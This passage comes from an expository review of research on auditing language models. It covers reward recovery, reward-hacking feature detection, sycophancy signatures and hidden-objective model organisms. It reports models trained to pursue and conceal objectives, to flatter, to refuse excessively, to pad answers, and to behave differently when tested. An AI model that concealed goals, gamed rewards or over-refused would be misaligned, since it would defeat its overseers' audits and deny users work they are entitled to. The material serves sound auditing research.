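In all three toxicity studies, the researchers had both the original model and the trained one, so they could have computed the log-ratio of any response directly. Under the closed form, this gives the response's reward up to a factor and a term that depends on the prompt, so a fitted reward has to offer something more.

Fitting a reward helps most when the auditor has samples but no probabilities. Bou and colleagues' method needs only texts from the two models, provided a separate encoder supplies the features. A fitted reward also averages over many responses, so it's less sensitive to the random errors that make the log-ratio of a rare response unreliable. Retraining on the fitted reward is a real test because, unlike the log-ratio, a reward with 2,048 weights can't reproduce every detail of a network with a billion parameters.

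The other possible advantage is a readable answer, but the published rewards don't provide one. Their components are the coordinates of an embedding, so a person can't interpret any individual weight. To learn that the reward favours politeness, or penalises one group's dialect, an auditor has to regress the log-ratios on components she can name. She could then judge how much is missing from her list by how much of the log-ratios those components fail to explain.

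The log-ratio would also help show where the errors in these experiments come from. Suppose the true reward of one continuation is 1 higher than that of another, but the difference is 0.6 when computed from the log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$, and 0.5 when computed from the fitted reward. Then 0.4 of the error arose because training didn't follow the closed form, and 0.1 came from the fit. An auditor with only the fitted reward would see a shortfall of 0.5 and might collect more pairs, which wouldn't reduce the 0.4 that came from training.

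### How large were the models?

The largest model in the three toxicity studies had 8 billion parameters, and most of the models had fewer than a billion. Li and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. None of these studies used a current frontier model.

How model size affects recovery is unclear. In *Learning from Failures*, recovery improved up to 360 million parameters and then got slightly worse at 410 million. The researchers don't claim a trend from this and name models with more than 70 billion parameters as the next step. Bou and colleagues found that going from 1 to 8 billion parameters helped noticeably with toxicity but hardly at all with helpfulness. Each model also supplied its own embeddings, so the larger one may have done better because its features were better, not because its reward was easier to recover.

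The trained models in Bou and colleagues' experiments differed from commercial models in more than size. They wrote continuations of about 20 tokens, and a single classifier supplied the whole reward. OpenAI combined several signals for GPT-4o, so an auditor would also have to infer the signals' relative weights. Researchers could test this on a small model by training it on three or four known signals, recording and hiding their weights, and checking whether an inverse method recovers them.

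## Can the method expose an objective the developers did not intend?

In the toxicity experiments, the researchers had chosen the reward themselves, so they knew what to look for. But a reward can also contain parts that nobody chose. For example, a reward model might give longer answers higher scores even when they are no better, and training would then teach the language model to pad its answers. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to find such parts with inverse reinforcement learning. It recovers a reward from the responses of a trained model and its reference model, splits that reward into readable features, and flags the features that seem responsible for reward hacking.

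### Recovering a reward by contrast

The method needs only samples from the two models. For each prompt $x$, the researchers take one response from the trained model and four from the reference model. They then train a network $R_\theta$ to pick out the trained model's response. The probability it gives to response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(x, y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R_\theta(x, y_j)}.$$

To see why this network should learn a reward, suppose that the trained model follows the closed form for KL-regularised training. If response $i$ is the one from the trained model, the probability of the whole set is

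$$\pi(y_i \mid x) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(R(x, y_i)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)} \prod_{j} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x).$$

The product on the right runs over all five responses, so neither it nor $Z(x)$ depends on which response came from the trained model. Bayes' rule divides this expression by its sum over all $i$, so both factors cancel. This leaves the formula for $P(i)$ with $R/\beta$ in place of $R_\theta$. The output of a network that guesses as well as possible therefore equals $R/\beta$ plus some function of the prompt. With one reference response instead of four, this is the logistic classifier that an auditor without access to probabilities could fit, except that a neural network replaces the weighted sum.

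In the earlier goblin example, the reward was 1 higher for the goblin answer and $\beta$ was 0.5. If a set contains one goblin answer and four plain ones, the probability that the goblin answer came from the trained model is $e^2/(e^2 + 4)$, or about 65%, compared with 20% if all five were equally likely.

Beigi and colleagues first tested how well their method recovered five known reward models, with Llama-2-7B as the reference model. Spearman's rank correlation ($\rho$) between the recovered and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The introduction to *IR³* claims at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only one of the five in the results table reaches that figure. The recovered reward ordered 84 to 88% of response pairs as the true reward did.

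The two rewards also agreed on 89 to 93% of the responses in their top tenths. This is surprisingly high, because the overlap would be only about 70% if both sets of scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Either the method recovers the reward unusually accurately at the top of the scale, where hacking matters most, or the measure is not the simple overlap that the paper describes.

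The researchers then used forward verification, training the reference model again on the recovered reward. The table compares the result with two ways of copying the trained model without an explicit reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of the original trained model.

| Model | Divergence from the original | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, untrained | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
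| Imitation of the original's responses | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO, original's responses ranked above the reference's | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original trained model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The retrained model earned 94% of the gain in true reward, but its divergence from the original is still 0.024, about half the reference model's 0.046 before any training. Although Beigi and colleagues call the recovered reward functionally equivalent to the true one, a policy can earn nearly the right reward and still behave differently, as in the experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues.

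The divergences are presumably averages per token. If 0.046 were the figure for whole responses, the two models would be so similar that the untrained one would have to win at least 35% of comparisons, but it won only 18%. Over a 300-token response, 0.024 per token adds up to about 7 nats, which is a large difference. The imitation result is odd, because copying the original's responses directly should reduce the divergence, but it hardly did.

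The recovery needs plenty of data. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 contrastive pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and doubling the data from there did not improve it. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B gave almost the same results as Llama-2-7B.

### Flagging the features behind a hack

The recovered reward is still a neural network, which nobody can read directly. Beigi and colleagues therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each internal state of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. The reward is a linear function of the network's last internal state, so splitting that state into a sum also splits the reward:

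$$\hat R(x, y) = c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x, y).$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any given response, and $\omega_i$ is the feature's fixed weight. This is again a weighted mixture of components, but the autoencoder finds them, so the analyst doesn't have to list them. The autoencoder's training penalises errors in the reconstructed state, with an extra penalty for errors that change the reward.

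To find out which features drive a known kind of hacking, the researchers collect labelled examples of it and proceed as follows:

1. For each feature, compute its average contribution $\omega_i f_i$ on the hacked examples, $\bar H_i$.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its contribution on ordinary responses.
3. Compute the hacking score, $H_i = (\bar H_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$.
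4. Flag the feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2.

Suppose a feature for restating the question usually contributes 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.6 on the hacked examples. Its score is 2.5, so the method flags it. A helpfulness feature might contribute 1.7 on the same examples, but if it usually contributes 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is only 0.4. Comparing against ordinary responses keeps the method from flagging features just because they usually contribute a lot to the reward.

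For a model that gave needlessly long answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o read the passages that activated each feature most and described what they had in common. Eight features were about verbose elaboration, six about restating things, five about unnecessary caveats and three about list-like padding. For a model that refused too much, the method flagged 19 features, covering stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety.

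The researchers then added up the contributions of the flagged features and used the size of the total to detect hacked responses. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Each simple rule in the last column was specific to one type of hacking.

| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Original reward | Simple rule |
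|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Excessive length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive refusal | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

For long answers, measuring the length already goes most of the way. The gain is larger for refusals, where no simple count works well.

Beigi and colleagues also use random resampling to check that the flagged features did not arise by chance. Chance is very unlikely anyway to raise the average of 100 examples above normal by twice the standard deviation of individual responses. Confounding is a more serious risk. If most of the labelled long answers were about history, features for historical topics would get high scores too. Comparing hacked and ordinary responses to the same prompts would reduce this risk.

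Retraining gives better evidence that the flagged features matter. The researchers tried four repairs. In three, they trained the model on a changed reward that left out the flagged features, penalised them, or capped their contribution. In the fourth, they sampled 16 responses per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the best one with little hacking. Before these repairs, the model refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Removing the flagged features from the reward lowered this to 10.8%, and penalising them lowered it to 8.2%. With the penalty, the share of harmful requests that the model properly refused went from 89.8% to 91.2%, so the penalty had not simply discouraged every kind of refusal. In the synthetic case, where a separate "gold" reward represented true quality, the penalty raised that reward from 3.52 to 4.38.

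These results concern kinds of hacking that the researchers already knew about. They write that the method finds its features "without being told what to look for", but someone had first labelled examples of each kind. They estimate that roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples are needed and acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unanticipated hacking. The decomposition itself needs no labels, so an auditor could read the features that contribute most to the reward and look for any that seem out of place. These experiments don't test whether she would notice an unfamiliar hack that way.

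### Reading trade-offs with a model of polite speech

Another way to get readable components is to borrow them from psychology. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* uses a model of polite speech that Yoon and others published in 2020. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake and privately gives it between one and five stars. The friend asks how it was, and the speaker chooses among eight replies, made up of four descriptive words and their negations. The value of reply $u$ when the true rating is $s$ is

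$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}[s \mid u] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \log P(\varphi \mid u),$$

where the probabilities are those of an imagined listener who has heard the reply. The *informational* component is high if the listener can work out the true rating. The *social* component is the number of stars that the listener will infer, so it is high for praise. The *presentational* component is about how the speaker comes across. The number $\varphi$ is the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants the listener to see, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness.

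Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" scores reasonably well on all three because it hints at the truth, avoids the harshest verdict and shows that the speaker cares about the friend's feelings. People asked to be both informative and kind tended to choose this sort of indirect reply.

The speaker chooses each reply with a probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha U(u))$, which is the Boltzmann model again. The researchers gave language models the same stories and counted their replies. They also asked each model whether, for example, "good" is a fair description of a three-star cake, because the formula depends on what the words mean to that model. They then used Bayesian inference to estimate $\alpha$, $\varphi$ and the three weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1.

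The fitted values responded sensibly to instructions. When the prompt told a model to make people feel good instead of giving informative feedback, $\varphi$ dropped sharply, the informational weight fell and the presentational weight rose. Instructions affected the language models more than they affected people, whose $\varphi$ was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind. On held-out data, the fitted values had half the squared error of random ones (0.03 against 0.06), but beating random values is a fairly weak test.

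Models that reasoned before answering had a $\varphi$ more than 0.2 higher than models that did not. However, the comparison was between GPT-4o and o4-mini, and between older and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, so reasoning was not the only difference.

The study suggests a low $\varphi$, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights as a signature of sycophancy. Such a speaker puts more weight on appearing kind than on making the listener feel good. Models showed this pattern when prompted to make people feel good. The study left tests on models *trained* to be sycophantic to future work, so it isn't known whether the signature would expose a hidden reward for flattery.

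They also tracked the weights during training, in eight runs that combined two base models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Preference data that emphasised harmlessness and helpfulness led to a higher social weight, while data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher informational weight. But the differences between the base models persisted, and Qwen kept a higher informational weight than Llama even in the runs where the same reward model scored both.

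That persistence matters to an auditor because the method fits the trained model without correcting for the reference model. The auditor can learn more about the reward from how the weights change between checkpoints than from their final values.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

The hardest test is a model whose developers have trained it to pursue an objective and hide it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. It exploited the supposed biases of reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and concealed that behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective.

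Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. Next, they scored its responses by how many relevant biases each one exploited, and used DPO to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

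Questioning the finished model then failed almost completely, as did asking it to write the *user's* next message or to complete a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original study, these last two techniques had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Examining the network's internals was more promising. A third-party sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model contained a feature that activated at the points where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding needless decimal places. But the same feature also responds to chemistry and technology, and the researchers aren't sure it would have led an auditor to the objective.

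AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Each behaviour is implanted in two ways, followed by two kinds of training against confessing it. A language model investigates and gets ten guesses at the behaviour after each investigation. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
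|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing many different raw texts | 58.0% |
| Writing many different user messages | 53.2% |
| Continuing many different half-written answers | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The way the makers implanted the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents about it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession. For the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

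Some of the difficulty may lie in the models, since an audit can easily miss a behaviour that a model rarely shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of 13 AuditBench models passed a check against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model.

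### Would reward inference work on these models?

None of the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench infers a reward. Beigi and colleagues did not test a model with a deliberately hidden objective, and neither did Bou and colleagues in their Bayesian audit.

Reward inference is worth trying because it doesn't depend on a model confessing its objective. Training a model not to confess changes what it says about itself, but in the replication this training did not reduce how often the model exploited the biases. If the model adds chocolate to recipes more often than its reference model does, the log-ratios will reflect it, whatever the model says about its goals.

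Most AuditBench models learned their behaviours by imitating conversations or documents, without a training reward, so AuditBench is not an ideal place to test whether the method can recover one. A recovered reward could still summarise how the models changed, but there would be no original reward to compare it with.

The replicated model is a better candidate because it was trained with DPO on responses that the researchers had ranked by a known score. An auditor could list the biases along with some decoys, compute the log-ratios of responses with and without each one, and check which get positive weights. The right reference model is the version from just before DPO, since log-ratios against the original Llama model would also include the effects of training on the documents.

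Even a perfect method would probably get part of the training reward wrong. The researchers removed all examples relevant to any of five biases from the DPO training data, yet DPO made the model exploit those five more often too. Reward inference would give them positive weights, although no training example had rewarded them. The weights would describe the policy correctly but not the training reward, as with the goblins that spread beyond the Nerdy personality. This might even help an auditor who is looking for a hidden objective, because she wants to know what the model will do.

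Hamidieh and colleagues also found the closed form least accurate for policies trained with DPO, so the sizes of the weights would be less reliable than their signs.

### Components that nobody listed

An auditor would be unlikely to list "chocolate in recipes" as a candidate component. If it is left out, its weight could end up on other components, as with the delivery robot's coins.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does not need a list. It runs the trained model and its base model on ordinary web text and, at every position, records the tokens whose logits training raised the most. It then counts how often each token is recorded. For a model trained on documents about baking, words such as "cake" rank at the top even when the text is unrelated to baking.

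The method ranks tokens by the change in their logits, which is close to reward inference. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term shared by all tokens at that position, so ranking by logit change gives the same order as ranking by log-ratio. On models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without anyone guessing the biases first. An auditor could use those tokens to list possible components of the reward and then estimate their weights.

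A list of tokens can be misleading too. One model had learned false facts about cake baking and code comments. When Kocher and colleagues grouped its tokens by co-occurrence, one group was about cakes and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of words in capitals from the headings of the artificial training documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn in *AuditBench* that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerged gradually. A preference for long answers or for agreeing with the user may not be tied to particular tokens, in which case sparse features or hand-written components would be more useful.

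### Rare and concealed behaviour

A behaviour can be rare because the model seldom produces it even in the right situation. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure such rates without drawing hundreds of thousands of samples. Like PoEM with a single expert, their method adds $c$ times each token's log-ratio to the reference model's log-probability. Setting $c = 0$ gives the reference model and $c = 1$ gives the trained one, while values outside that range exaggerate the difference between them. Training has made the failure they study rarer, so they use a negative $c$ to reverse the training until the failure is common.

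In the main example, a model trained to write secure code occasionally compares two passwords in a way that leaks information. Two thousand samples typically contain no failure, but at $c = -4.5$, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. The method also uses the token probabilities of those failures to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with $c$, then extends the line back to the real model to estimate its failure rate. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate measured directly. The method worked for rates as low as 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled samples.

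An auditor looking for behaviour that training *encouraged* would go in the other direction. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and one in 100,000 under the trained model. Its log-ratio is then log 10, and at $c = 4$ its probability rises to about 1 in 100, so a few hundred samples should contain it. Under the closed form, this is equivalent to training on the same reward with $\beta$ a quarter as large. Reichherzer and colleagues did not test this use. Their estimates also need the token probabilities of both models and a definition of the failure, so they can't replace the search for unknown behaviours, though an auditor could at least read the exaggerated samples.

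Exaggeration doesn't help if the behaviour is rare because its trigger is rare. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. If no prompt mentions Anthropic, the responses contain no evidence of this behaviour, and no inverse method can recover a reward for it. The investigator rarely found it in ordinary chat. When the investigator could have the model write user messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. An auditor could collect prompts this way before estimating any weights, although stronger concealment made the technique fail in the replication.

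A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a reward inferred from the test would then describe only its behaviour under testing.
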